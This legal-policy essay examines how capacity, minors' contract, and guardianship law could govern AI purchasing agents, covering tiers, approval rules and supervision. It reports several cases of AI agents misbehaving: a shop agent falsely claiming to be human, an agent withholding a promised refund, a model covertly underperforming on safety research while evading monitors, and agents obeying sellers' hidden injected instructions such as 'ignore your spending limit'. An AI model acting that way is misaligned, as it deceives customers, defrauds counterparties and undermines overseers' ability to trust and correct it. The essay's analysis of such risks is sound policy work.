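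Ruck Keene and colleagues give the fullest defence of functional tests. They argue that the tests were never meant to measure anything inside a mind. Assessors have to give reasons for their conclusion about a particular decision, and a memory test score can't settle the matter because such scores correlate with ability only across groups. Ruck Keene and colleagues accept that capacity is partly a social construct, but say courts need it to decide when to hold someone to a contract. They doubt that the committee speaks for everyone it means to protect, such as people with severe dementia. They also argue that if courts followed a person's "will and preferences" instead, people would disagree about what those were.

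English and German courts and the European Court of Human Rights have kept functional tests. The committee itself later recommended that Australia adopt a reform plan that assumes such tests need not discriminate. So the objection has had little practical success for human beings, though Ruck Keene and colleagues credit it with making courts take support more seriously.

The complaint about discrimination doesn't apply to software unless AI agents come to have interests of their own. The complaint about inner workings has more force, since nobody can fully explain how a language model reaches a decision, and its written reasoning is an unreliable guide. When Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it. But an assessor can run software a thousand times from the same starting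 point, changing one fact each time, which no doctor can do with a patient.

### Measuring the abilities in software

The four abilities all translate into experiments on behaviour.

| Ability | A test for the office-supplies agent | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Give it quotations with traps, such as a price per item that looks like a price per box | It reports a cost of $400 for a $4,000 order |
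| Retain | State the cap once, then add fifty orders and a hundred messages | It exceeds the cap |
| Use or weigh | Offer the same goods at $4,900 and at $5,100 | It buys both times |
| Communicate | Compare its messages with its logs | It tells the seller that a manager approved an order nobody saw |

The test of using or weighing information avoids the committee's objection about inner workings, because if a change in the price changes the decision in the right way, the AI agent is using the price, however it does so. The retention test has to be stricter than the one in English law, because an AI agent that forgets its earlier orders may split a large purchase into small ones without noticing. Under the English test, a person may forget the information once she has decided.

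An assessor also needs to know how many trials are enough. If an AI agent gets a share *p* of orders wrong, its chance of getting *n* in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After a thousand faultless orders, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a firm placing 2,600 orders a year would have about eight bad ones.

### AI agents that run shops

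In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. It started with $1,000 and finished with less than $800, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost.

Claudius understood more than these results suggest. When an employee questioned giving a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. An English assessor would probably have passed it on understanding information but failed it on using or weighing that information.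 It would also have done badly on communication, since it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist and once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, gave it better tools and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive, and The Decoder reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The chief executive still approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Both agents also favoured a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

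The compulsory checks resemble the practicable help that English law requires before anyone judges that a person lacks capacity. Assessors should therefore test an AI agent with the tools and procedures it will use, since the same model may fail without them.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model manages vending machines for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it. A capacity test would not catch this, because people who commit fraud have full legal capacity. A test of AI agents needs a separate check for honesty, or the law has to rely on holding someone liable for the fraud.

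In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco, Andon Market, with a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. An AI agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and far too many candles. The company has since moved into cafés, where an AI agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026).

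This evidence comes from visits to one experimental business, with no shop run by people for comparison. Still, the candles show a difficulty with testing capacity decision by decision. Each order may have been sensible when Luna placed it, but the mistake was in the total. In *JB* the judges required a court to define "the matter" before assessing capacity. Here the matter should be stocking a shop, not buying a box of candles.

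Controlled studies of AI agents in markets give more exact results. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market with 100 AI agents buying for customers and 300 selling for businesses. All the models strongly tended to take the first offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. Sellers' hidden instructions diverted all payments by some models, including GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them. Firms now use much newer models, so these figures don't show what current agents can do, but the differences between models of the same year are a good reason to test each one.

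In Project Deal, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents traded real goods belonging to 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model, and they got worse deals without noticing. A firm might likewise keep an incompetent buying agent for years, so an outside test could help even a firm that expects to cover the losses from its own mistakes.

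### Where a pass stops being reliable

An AI agent's good result on one task may predict little about its performance on the next. Claudius learned to price its stock but still favored the onion contract. A person who can run a shop can usually also tell when a deal is odd enough to ask a lawyer about, and much of the law of capacity relies on such abilities occurring together.

An update can also invalidate an agent's earlier pass. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI agents choose products from mock shopping pages. Later models were better at choosing when one product was clearly best, but they still favoured certain positions on the page. Those positions differed between versions, and an update could drastically change which products sold. Two versions could both pass a test of whether they keep to the cap, yet buy from different sellers.

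The way a task is framed can also affect an agent's performance. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as AI capabilities research, but only about 10% when it was presented as safety research. The model did not disclose the difference, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop coincided with signs of ethical doubts in the model. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

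A buying agent might, without telling anyone, do worse work for a tobacco company than for a hospital. This is a volitional failure, because the agent has the ability to do better and does not use it. An assessor who tested it only on orders for a fictional stationery shop would miss the problem. The test orders should therefore include the deployer's actual business and the same purchase described in several ways.

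### Tiers of permission

A legislator could tie an AI agent's spending limit per order to its test results. Suppose the aim is to keep the expected loss on any order at or below $5, and a failed order loses its full price. If the agent completes *n* test orders without a failure, its failure rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*, so the limit can be 5*n*/3 dollars.

| Faultless test orders | Highest likely failure rate | Limit per order |
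|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $5,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | $20,000 |

Simulated orders also ease the problem of updates, because each new version could work through 12,000 of them overnight.

The arithmetic holds only if real orders resemble the test orders. A fraudster who finds one message that fools the AI agent will send it repeatedly, so the tests need hostile sellers and the firm still needs a daily limit. Developers could also train their models on the test, so an outside assessor should write new orders each time. The assessor should also publish reasons for the result, in more detail for the higher tiers. Ruck Keene and colleagues similarly say that assessments of people should explain their conclusions in detail that matches the gravity and urgency of the decision.

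The AI agent's credential could state its tier, and sellers would see only that. A driving licence works similarly, since an examiner tests the driver once and a car-hire clerk checks only the card. Gurbai's example of bankruptcy suggests a simple rule for demotion. The agent's tier could fall automatically whenever an invoice stayed unpaid for sixty days, without anyone having to judge the software's abilities again.

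A drafter may not need a capacity test. Under agency law, a shop is bound by its sixteen-year-old assistant's sales even if nobody has tested her capacity. If a firm must pay the full price of whatever its AI agent orders, the seller gains little from testing the agent. Testing is worthwhile where the firm's liability is capped, where the AI agent contracts on its own account, or where customers cannot judge the AI agent that acts for them, as in Project Deal.

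### Ability and the developer's liability

Some proposals would tie an AI system's legal status to its abilities. In *Legal Personhood and AI* (2024), law professor Nadia Batenka relates the size and quality of a system's bundle of rights and duties to how far it has the characteristics that courts might look for, such as autonomy, awareness or intention. On the usual view, the bundle grows with these characteristics. Batenka would invert the scale, so that the more autonomous a system is, the fewer rights and duties it has in its own name.

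The reason is that a developer may be able to avoid liability if its AI system is a legal person. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a power grid. On the usual scale, a developer is liable if its chatbot tells a user how to bring the grid down, but not if its highly autonomous model brings the grid down by itself. On the inverted scale, the developer is liable for the autonomous model and not for the chatbot.

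Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident would cause $10 million in harm and that $200,000 of testing would cut its likelihood from 5% to 1%. The testing then prevents $400,000 of expected harm. A developer that has to pay for the accident will do the testing, but one with a liability shield will skip it and save the $200,000. On the usual scale, the shield therefore discourages testing of the models that most need it.

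Inverting the scale would fix this for the most capable agents, but it would protect the developers of simple chatbots from liability instead. Simple chatbots also cause losses, as Air Canada's did. Developers would have a new reason to make their models look less autonomous than they are. Some models already underperform without disclosing it, so an assessor would struggle to tell a weak model from one that its developer had trained to score badly.

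The forum post praises the inverted scale but notes that Batenka does not settle who pays when the developer is bankrupt or unknown, or when another AI system built the model. According to the post, it would also be immoral to permanently deny rights to a system that can suffer, and unwise to leave highly capable systems with no prospect except being property or being deleted.

Both scales assume that an AI system's status reduces its developer's liability, but a statute can prevent that reduction. The office-supplies agent could move up the tiers as it passed harder tests while the firm and the developer stayed just as liable. Testing would then be worthwhile at every level of ability. The firm would gain only convenience from a higher tier, because sellers would ship larger orders without telephoning first.

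## Deciding which contracts bind

No matter how carefully an assessor tests an AI agent, some of its orders will go wrong, and a statute has to settle whether those orders bind anyone. Courts and legislators settled the same question long ago for people who cannot protect their own interests in a deal, especially minors.

### Minors in American and English law

In most American states, someone under eighteen can cancel almost any contract until a reasonable time after turning eighteen, but the adult on the other side cannot. If she keeps the goods and goes on paying well after her eighteenth birthday, she ratifies the contract and loses the right to cancel.

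A minor who cancels a contract must return whatever she still has of what she received under it, but states disagree about who pays if it has lost value. In a 1980 Wisconsin case, a minor had bought an old Oldsmobile for $1,250, and the engine failed within weeks. He recovered what he had paid and owed nothing for the damage. In 1992, Tennessee's highest court heard the case of a sixteen-year-old who had paid $4,900 in cash for a pickup truck and driven it for nine months until the engine gave out. It held that a seller who had dealt fairly and received the price could keep reasonable compensation for use and wear.

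*Transactions of Minors in English and German Law* (Brunold, 2022) describes a slightly different rule in England, where the contract is valid but only the minor can enforce it. A six-year-old did so after he lost an eye to a defective toy catapult. In 1914, a fraud claim failed even against a minor who had lied about his age to borrow money, because damages would have amounted to repaying the loan.

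The main exception is for necessaries, which are goods that suit the minor's condition in life and that he needs. Once the seller has delivered them, the minor owes a reasonable price, which may be less than the agreed one. The seller has to prove that the minor did not already have enough of such goods, even if the seller had no way of knowing. In 1908 a tailor failed to recover the price of eleven fancy waistcoats from a Cambridge student whose father had already supplied him with enough clothes.

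English judges never treat goods that a minor buys for a business as necessaries. The law therefore fully protects a sixteen-year-old who orders stock for her own shop and gives her supplier no protection. If a legislator copied this rule for AI agents, a firm could escape exactly the purchases it uses its agents to make.

Sellers have more protection when the buyer is an adult who lacks capacity. In England, such an adult's contract binds her unless the other party knew that she did not understand it, so a shop that did not know this can enforce a sale to a customer with dementia. American courts also limit cancellation if the terms were fair and the other side did not know of the illness. In Germany, by contrast, the contract of an adult with a lasting mental disturbance is void whatever the shop knew, though a cheap everyday purchase stands once the goods have been handed over and paid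 for.

### Capacity by domain in German law

Sections 104 to 113 of the German Civil Code, available in English in LawEuro's *Title 1. Capacity to contract*, give parents control over their children's contracts. A child under seven cannot even accept a gift of sweets. From seven to seventeen, a child needs a parent's consent for any contract that puts her under a legal duty. This includes bargains, because a child who buys a €500 bicycle for €50 still has to pay the €50.

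A contract that a minor makes without the parents' consent takes effect only if they later approve it. The seller can ask them to decide, and if they do not answer within two weeks, the contract fails. Until they approve, the seller can usually withdraw, unless it knew the buyer was a minor. This way, a seller who did not know does not have to keep its price open while the parents wait to see whether the market price changes.

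A limit on a child's permission to buy something applies even if the seller cannot see it. In Brunold's example, parents tell a bicycle shop that their child may buy a bicycle, then tell the child to spend no more than €300. If the child buys a more expensive one, the sale is invalid even though the shop honestly relied on the parents' statement. A German textbook proposes a way to protect the shop. Under agency law, the shop could have relied on apparent authority.

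Section 110, the pocket-money rule, makes a purchase effective from the start if the child pays with money her parents gave her for that purpose or to spend as she likes. She must have paid in full, so she cannot go into debt this way. According to Heidelberg University's model answer to a law-school problem, money to spend as she likes does not necessarily cover every purchase. A German court held in 1910 that a minor who won the lottery with a ticket bought from his pocket money could not use the winnings to buy a car without consent.

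Section 112 is the closest existing model for an AI agent with a limited field. If parents authorise a child to run a business and the family court approves, the child has full capacity for the transactions that the business entails. A sixteen-year-old with an authorised bicycle repair shop can order €40 or €4,000 of tyres without asking anyone. She still needs the court's approval to borrow money, which Brunold thinks makes it very difficult to run a substantial business. Her parents can withdraw the authorisation only with the court's approval, so her suppliers can rely on it. Section 113 gives a child similar capacity for matters connected with a job, without court approval.

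Courts apply section 112 strictly. In AG Schweinfurt's *Ermächtigung zum selbstständigen Betrieb eines Erwerbsgeschäfts* (2023), a first-instance decision from Bavaria, a father wanted his child to run a solar power installation. The child had average marks, had attended a seminar on self-employment and knew as much about solar panels as others of the same age. The court refused approval because the child did not grasp the legal, tax and bookkeeping questions. It held that technical skill was not enough and that the low financial risk was irrelevant.

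The court ignored the low risk because the child's welfare was at stake. For an AI agent, the amount at risk should matter most, since the rule would exist to protect the people who trade with it. A drafter must also decide who owes the money, because a child with capacity under section 112 owes her business debts herself, while the office-supplies agent buys for the firm.

### Three rules for the laptop order

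A drafter could adapt the doctrines of graded legal capacity into three rules for an AI agent's order: the deployer may cancel it, it takes effect only after approval, or it binds if it falls within a set domain or spending limit.

If the firm may cancel, as a minor can in Wisconsin, it returns the laptops and the seller loses $6,000, even though the firm chose and configured the AI agent. Under a rule closer to Tennessee's, the firm could cancel only if it paid for the laptops' lost value, so it would bear the $6,000.

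If every order waits for approval, a seller that asks first and holds the goods loses only time, while one that ships at once risks the $6,000. Two weeks is far too long for software that trades in seconds, so a statute might allow one working day for approval. Approval also takes up managers' attention. A firm that places 2,600 orders a year would have ten to approve every working day, and its managers would soon approve them without reading. If only the 2% of orders above $5,000 needed approval, there would be one a week.

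The third rule combines easily with the second, as it does in German law, where a child's contracts outside her authorised business still need her parents' consent. Orders for paper and toner up to $5,000 would bind the firm at once, and the $40,000 order would need a manager's consent. The seller must be able to see the limit, for instance in the AI agent's credential. Otherwise sellers, like the bicycle shop, could not safely rely on any order.

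A spending limit is easier to apply than a limit on the kind of goods. The seller's software can compare a $40,000 price with a $5,000 limit, but it cannot determine whether a laptop is an office supply. A drafter can let sellers rely on a published list of product categories and hold the firm to any purchase that arguably falls within it. The drafter should not copy the presumption in section 113 that permission for one job covers others of the same kind, because a manager who approved one $8,000 printer might then be treated as having approved every later one.

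| Rule | Effect of the $40,000 order | Who loses $6,000 if the firm refuses the laptops |
|---|---|---|
| The firm may cancel | It binds until the firm cancels | The seller |
| The firm may cancel but must pay for lost value | It binds until the firm cancels | The firm |
| Every order waits for approval | None until a manager approves | The seller, if it shipped without asking |
| Orders within a visible limit bind and others wait | None until a manager approves | The seller, if it shipped without asking |
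| The firm set a limit that the seller could not see | It binds | The firm |

A prepaid card has much the same effect as the fourth row but needs no credential. If the firm loads $5,000 onto the card and the AI agent has no other way to pay, any purchase that goes through is final, as under the pocket-money rule. With such a card, the payment for the laptops would have failed.

### Whom cancellation would protect

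Protecting a teenager at a shop's expense is defensible, because the shop can ask her age and she cannot quickly acquire an adult's judgement. It is much harder to defend protecting a firm that buys through an AI agent at the seller's expense. The firm saves wages by using the agent. If it could cancel freely, it would keep the good orders and return the bad ones, and it would have little reason to set a spending limit in its own payment system.

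Sellers would pass on the cost. If one order in a thousand ended in a $6,000 loss, they would need to add $6 to every order from an AI agent, and careful firms would pay as much as careless ones. Some sellers would refuse to deal with AI agents, just as lenders avoid minors.

The rule works even worse if both businesses use AI agents and both may cancel. Suppose delivery of the laptops is a month away. If their market price rises to $43,000, the seller cancels and sells them elsewhere, and if it falls to $37,000, the buyer cancels and buys elsewhere. The contract stands only if the price barely moves, and then neither side needed it much. So between businesses, orders within a visible limit should bind both sides.

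### Consumers who use AI agents

Approval rules are easier to justify when the deployer is a consumer. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) raises the concern that consumers may lack the expertise to judge how well their AI agents perform, and the results of Anthropic's Project Deal support it.

European law may already require the consumer's approval in practice. Consumers must explicitly acknowledge that an online order obliges them to pay. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) notes that it is unresolved whether an AI agent can do this for them. If courts decide that it cannot, consumers will have to click to confirm every purchase themselves. Busch would prefer proportionate rules that distinguish an AI agent whose user confirms each step from one that buys on its own.

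*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes a "traffic light" system that ties authorisation to the risk of the task, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an AI agent. For a household, the green level could cover groceries up to $200, and the amber level could cover a $1,200 sofa. Loans and guarantees would belong on the list, much as German law excludes borrowing from a minor's business capacity.

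A consumer's right to cancel still leaves someone with a loss. If the shop takes back the sofa and can resell it for only $900, it loses $300. Shops in the European Union already bear some such losses, because consumers can return most goods bought online within fourteen days. American consumers have no such general right. A legislator could instead make the company that provides the AI agent reimburse the shop. If one purchase in 500 went wrong this way, reimbursement would cost an average of 60 cents a purchase, and the provider could reduce that by improving the software. Busch notes that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide such losses between the consumer, the provider and the trader.

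The law should protect only the consumer, as it protects only the minor in England. The shop's AI agent would bind the shop, while purchases by the consumer's agent above her limit would need her approval. If two consumers' AI agents agree on the sale of a used bicycle, a right to cancel would protect one amateur only by disadvantaging another, so both consumers should approve the sale before the bicycle changes hands.

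According to the European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, an expert group has been helping since July 2026 to develop model terms for AI contracting and guidance on choosing a system. The Commission has scheduled public webinars for 9 and 10 December. The project is mainly for small and medium-sized businesses, but model terms help only those whose counterparties accept them.

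### Sellers who mislead an AI agent

Suppose the seller's web page contains white text on a white background, stating that the customer's limit is now $50,000 and that it needs forty laptops. No human visitor sees the text, but the office-supplies agent reads it and orders forty laptops at $1,000 each. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* mentions a real incident involving Google's Antigravity platform, and criticises the Act for holding the providers of AI agents only to general cybersecurity requirements. Busch finds a similar gap in consumer law, which protects people from dark patterns, designs that trick them into choices, but gives no equivalent protection to the AI agents that act for them.

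General contract law can fill part of the gap. Under section 123 of the German Civil Code, a person deceived into making a contract can cancel it. The firm would not owe the compensation that a German buyer owes after cancelling for its own mistake, so the seller would take the laptops back and bear the $6,000 itself. If someone else planted the text, such as a reviewer who earns commission on sales, the firm can cancel only if the seller knew or ought to have known about it.

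The seller might reply that it deceived nobody, because no human read the text. But Linarelli (2019) argues in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract* that common-law courts judge agreement by outward words and conduct, so an AI system advanced enough to bargain with people could be a contracting party even without human-like intentions. By the same reasoning, a court that holds the firm to what its software appeared to accept can also consider the text the seller gave the software.

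Undue influence fits less well. It protects people whose will someone has overcome, usually by abusing their trust or putting them under heavy pressure. In 1966 a California court allowed a teacher to seek to undo his resignation, which school officials had obtained at his home after his arrest and forty hours without sleep. An AI agent doesn't get tired or frightened, but customers can wear it down, as staff did with Anthropic's shop agent. A customer's software could send a thousand requests for a discount in an hour, each worded differently. Judges would struggle to say when this stops being haggling, and a deployer can prevent the problem by setting a minimum price that the agent can't change.

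Unconscionability concerns grossly unfair bargains. Section 138 of the German Civil Code makes a contract void if one side exploits the other's inexperience or lack of sound judgement to obtain something clearly disproportionate to what it gives in return. That could help a firm that was charged $2,500 for a $1,000 laptop, but not one that paid the market price for forty laptops it did not want.

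The law of mistake covers that case better. An American court can release a party from a contract made by mistake if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know about it. Both are true of the seller that planted the text. The firm would also have a good case under the Singapore judges' test in the Quoine dispute, because a person wrote the text to exploit the error. The same reasoning protects sellers. In 2023 a customer persuaded a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and nobody could seriously believe that the dealer meant it.

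Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act adds two rules on errors. One applies when two parties agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it. That party can cancel if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. Suppose the seller had agreed to send back any order above $10,000 for confirmation but shipped the laptops without doing so. The firm could argue that it may cancel. But the drafters wrote the section for errors in transmission, and a bad decision by the AI agent may not count as one.

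A second rule lets a shopper undo an order if she typed 40 instead of 4. She must give prompt notice, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The rule does not help her if her AI agent makes the mistake, but legislators could extend it to errors by an individual's AI agent.

To deal with manipulation, a statute could adapt the English rule on adults who lack capacity, so that an order does not bind the deployer if the counterparty caused the AI agent's error or knew of it. The rule should not treat all hidden text as manipulation. The post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that traders might give AI agents more detailed, structured information than people could use, and a shop could reasonably keep that information, such as a battery's capacity, off the visible page. But no honest seller needs to include an instruction like "ignore your spending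 limit." Because a website can show software a different page from the one it shows people, the AI agent should save a copy of each page it relied on. Otherwise the deployer may be unable to prove what the seller planted.

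## Appointing a supervisor

If an order above the AI agent's limit needs approval, someone must be available to approve it, and someone may also need to review the orders below the limit. The most detailed law on this kind of supervision governs guardians, who answer to a court for the decisions they make for their wards.

### Guardianship by degrees

Guardianship used to be all or nothing. Until 2023 an Irish court could make an adult a ward under a statute of 1871, and she lost control of her money and much else. Modern statutes let a judge find that a person cannot make particular decisions and appoint a guardian with power over only those decisions. The guardian must act for the ward's benefit, account for her money and submit to regular reviews. The appointment ends if the ward recovers or the guardian abuses the power.

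Ireland's current law, set out in the Law Reform Commission's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015), has three tiers. Suppose a widow whose memory is failing wants to sell her house. At the lowest tier, she appoints an assistant, who gathers the papers, explains them and helps her communicate what she wants. The assistant may not decide anything, and the sale counts as the widow's own decision for all purposes.

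At the middle tier she appoints a relative or friend she trusts as her co-decision-maker. A public official, the Director of the Decision Support Service, registers the agreement once a doctor or other health professional has confirmed that she can make the decision with this help. Any sale that either of them then makes alone is void. The co-decision-maker must go along with her wishes unless he can foresee serious harm to her or someone else, so he cannot block the sale merely because he would have waited for a better price. Nobody can later challenge a joint decision by arguing that she lacked capacity, which protects the buyer.

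If a person cannot decide even with help, a court may make the decision itself or appoint a representative to act for her. The representative's powers must be no wider and last no longer than necessary. The representative must find out what she wants as far as possible, list her assets and debts within three months, and report every year on each transaction. The court reviews its finding of incapacity at least once a year, or at least every three years if she is unlikely to recover.

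American states write their own guardianship laws, often from models by the Uniform Law Commission, a non-profit body of lawyers and judges. Under the current model, *The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2017), a guardian looks after a person's care and a conservator looks after her property. A court may not appoint either if something less restrictive would do, such as help making her own decisions, technological assistance or an order for one transaction. The Kansas Judicial Council gives the sale of a house as an example of such a transaction. Kansas has enacted its own version of the model, in force since January 2026, according to the Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2025).

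A court that appoints a guardian can grant only some of the available powers, an arrangement called a limited guardianship. The Hawaii House of Representatives' *H.B. No. 1440* (2023), a bill to adopt the model, would have the court state the limits on the guardian's powers in the letters of office, the document that proves the guardian's authority, and issue new letters whenever it narrowed those powers. A bank clerk could then check the letters to see what the guardian may do, much as a seller could check an AI agent's credential.

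Both laws prefer the least restrictive measure that works, but Ireland offers a lasting arrangement for joint decisions, while the American model relies more on limited appointments and single orders. As a last resort, both let someone decide in the ward's place, a practice the United Nations disability committee rejects.

### Guardians of gods and rivers

Some legal persons never gain the capacity to act. In Indian law, a consecrated Hindu idol can own land and go to court. A manager, the *shebait*, looks after its property, and judges have compared the shebait's powers to those of someone managing an infant heir's estate.

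An idol's manager may have interests of his own. In 1925 the Privy Council, then the highest court for British India, heard a dispute between brothers over whether one could move the family's idol to his own house. The judges held that the idol's interest in where it was kept mattered, and that a disinterested "next friend", someone who conducts a lawsuit for a person unable to do so, should represent it. In 1967 India's Supreme Court let a worshipper sue on an idol's behalf because the manager had sold its property improperly and would not act. In 2019 the deity Ram Lalla won the disputed site at Ayodhya in a suit that a retired judge had filed as its next friend in 1989.

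New Zealand's parliament gave the Whanganui River two human representatives. The government nominates one, and the Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate the other. The representatives act in the river's name. Because the river cannot give them instructions, the statute sets out the values they must follow.

An Indian attempt to do the same for the Ganges was challenged partly because the guardians' own liability was unclear. In March 2017 a court in the state of Uttarakhand declared the river a legal person and named senior officials as its guardians. The state government appealed, asking among other things whether officials would have to compensate the families of people who drowned in floods. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

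The idol is a better model for an AI agent than the river is. Its founder chose its purpose, someone manages its property for that purpose, and outsiders can go to court if the manager betrays it. For the office-supplies agent, those outsiders would be the sellers.

### Who checks the guardian

A ward who cannot manage her money may not notice that her guardian is stealing it. Under the Irish Act, anyone may complain to the Director, who can also investigate without a complaint. The American model leaves supervision to the court, which can tell relatives or others about suspicious actions so that they serve as what the Uniform Law Commission calls "extra sets of eyes and ears". Kansas courts must appoint a lawyer for every adult who faces guardianship, whether or not she can afford one, and the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel (2025) reports that the lawyer must now follow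 the client's instructions.

These checks often fail. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, examined twenty cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. The courts had failed to screen the guardian properly in six of the cases and to oversee the guardian in twelve. The investigators also applied for certification as guardians in four states under invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and were certified in all four.

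The Office chose cases where abuse had happened, so those cases do not show how common abuse is. In 2016 it reported that nobody knew the national extent of abuse by guardians, because the data were too poor. A Senate committee estimated in 2018 that guardians were responsible for about 1.3 million American adults and $50 billion of their assets. Courts had supervised guardians for generations and still could not count the cases of abuse. This suggests that creating a register of AI agents would not be enough to ensure that they are supervised.

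Errors by AI agents are sometimes easier to catch. The firm will notice a $40,000 invoice, and an unpaid seller will complain. Nobody complains about losses too small or too well hidden to notice, such as a 3% commission that steers every purchase to one seller, or the worse deals that people with weaker AI agents unknowingly got in Anthropic's experiment. A supervisor can find those losses only by investigating without waiting for a complaint, so a drafter should copy the Irish Director's power to do so.

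### Whom the supervisor serves

A guardian or conservator works for the ward. If a ward orders $40,000 of laptops without understanding what she is doing, her conservator should try to get her out of the contract. A supervisor who protected the AI agent's $10,000 fund as loyally would use every available defence against the sellers the fund is meant to benefit.

The AI agent has no known interests for a supervisor to protect, so a statute that borrowed the guardian's duties would have to name new beneficiaries. The supervisor could have a duty to the firm to manage the AI agent carefully, to sellers to keep the register entry accurate and the fund intact, and to the public to suspend the AI agent if it breaks the law. These duties will sometimes conflict, for example when the AI agent gets better credit terms by overstating the firm's solvency and the firm wants it left running. The statute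 should put the duties to outsiders first, since the firm, unlike outsiders, can protect itself by contract.

Four candidates could do the job.

The firm that deploys the office-supplies agent is its obvious supervisor. It knows what it needs, pays for most mistakes and can change the spending limit at once. The single owner in Delaware's draft law on artificial intelligence companies would be in a similar position. But the firm profits from some kinds of misconduct, as in the case of the overstated solvency.

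The developer can inspect the model, retrain it and withdraw it from every customer at once, but it has a serious conflict of interest. The Irish Act bars the owner of a care home from representing a resident unless the two are close family, and a developer that earns commission on the firm's purchases is in much the same position. A drafter could still require the developer to provide reliable logs and a working off-switch.

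The supervisor could be a licensed professional, such as an accountant or a professional conservator, who could lose her licence and whose insurance could cover claims. If she charges $100 an hour and spends three minutes on an order, each approval costs $5. That is 0.1% of a $5,000 order but 2.3% of a $218 one, the average that Forter found for AI agents at online shops. She would also need to know whether she must pay for the AI agent's mistakes. If one approved order in a thousand caused a $6,000 loss and she had to cover it, she would need to charge another $6 an order, more than she charges for her time. She should therefore be liable only for her own carelessness. Somebody also has to check that she exists, which the four American states failed to do.

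**A public body** could not sensibly approve purchases as small as toner. But it could keep the register for AI agents, investigate, and apply to remove bad supervisors, as the Irish Director does for adults.

For most commercial AI agents, the deployer should probably supervise the agent daily, and a public body should check on the deployer. A professional supervisor is worth the fee when the deployer has a conflict of interest or has disappeared, or when a consumer's AI agent makes a large purchase that the consumer cannot judge.

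### Approval, co-decision or later review

The Irish tiers can be translated into ways of supervising the office-supplies agent.

| Irish tier | Who decides for the widow | Equivalent for the AI agent | The $40,000 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The widow | It orders alone, and a manager answers its questions and reviews its orders later | It goes out, and the manager finds it at the next review |
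| Co-decision-maker | The widow and her friend together | An order needs the AI agent's credential and a manager's signature | It has no effect until the manager signs |
| Representative | The representative | It only proposes orders, and a manager places them | It never leaves the firm unless the manager sends it |

The rule that nobody can challenge a joint decision for lack of capacity is worth copying. A seller who receives both the AI agent's credential and a manager's signature could then ship the laptops without worrying that the firm will plead a software error. If the manager's authority had lapsed before he signed, the seller would need a different rule. The Irish Act voids a decision that a disqualified representative makes alone, but anyone who relied on it can still recover damages, which here would be the seller's $6,000.

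The co-decision-maker has a duty to go along with the widow because it is her house and her life. That duty should not carry over to AI agents. A manager should be free to refuse an agent's purchase order for any reason, including that he would rather buy next month.

In the last row the roles are reversed. The AI agent acts as the assistant, gathering information and making suggestions, and the manager decides. Irish law forbids the assistant to decide, but it treats the outcome as the appointer's own decision. A manager who approves whatever the software proposes would likewise be bound by orders he had barely read.

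### How much one person can supervise

Guardianship assumes that a guardian has few decisions to make. A professional with twenty wards who each need ten serious decisions a year makes 200 a year, or less than one per working day.

Suppose an AI agent makes 5,000 purchases a day for a chain of shops, and a person can concentrate on approvals for six hours (360 minutes) a day. If each approval takes *m* minutes, one person can handle 360/*m* a day, so the chain needs 5,000*m*/360 people to approve every purchase.

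| Time for each approval | Approvals per person per day | People needed for 5,000 purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 720 | 7 |
| 3 minutes | 120 | 42 |
| 10 minutes | 36 | 139 |

A supervisor can see in thirty seconds that $40,000 is too much for stationery, but comparing three quotations might take ten minutes. A chain with 139 people to do that would probably not need the AI agent. Requiring approval for every order therefore suits a firm that places ten orders a day or a household buying a sofa, but very few other deployers.

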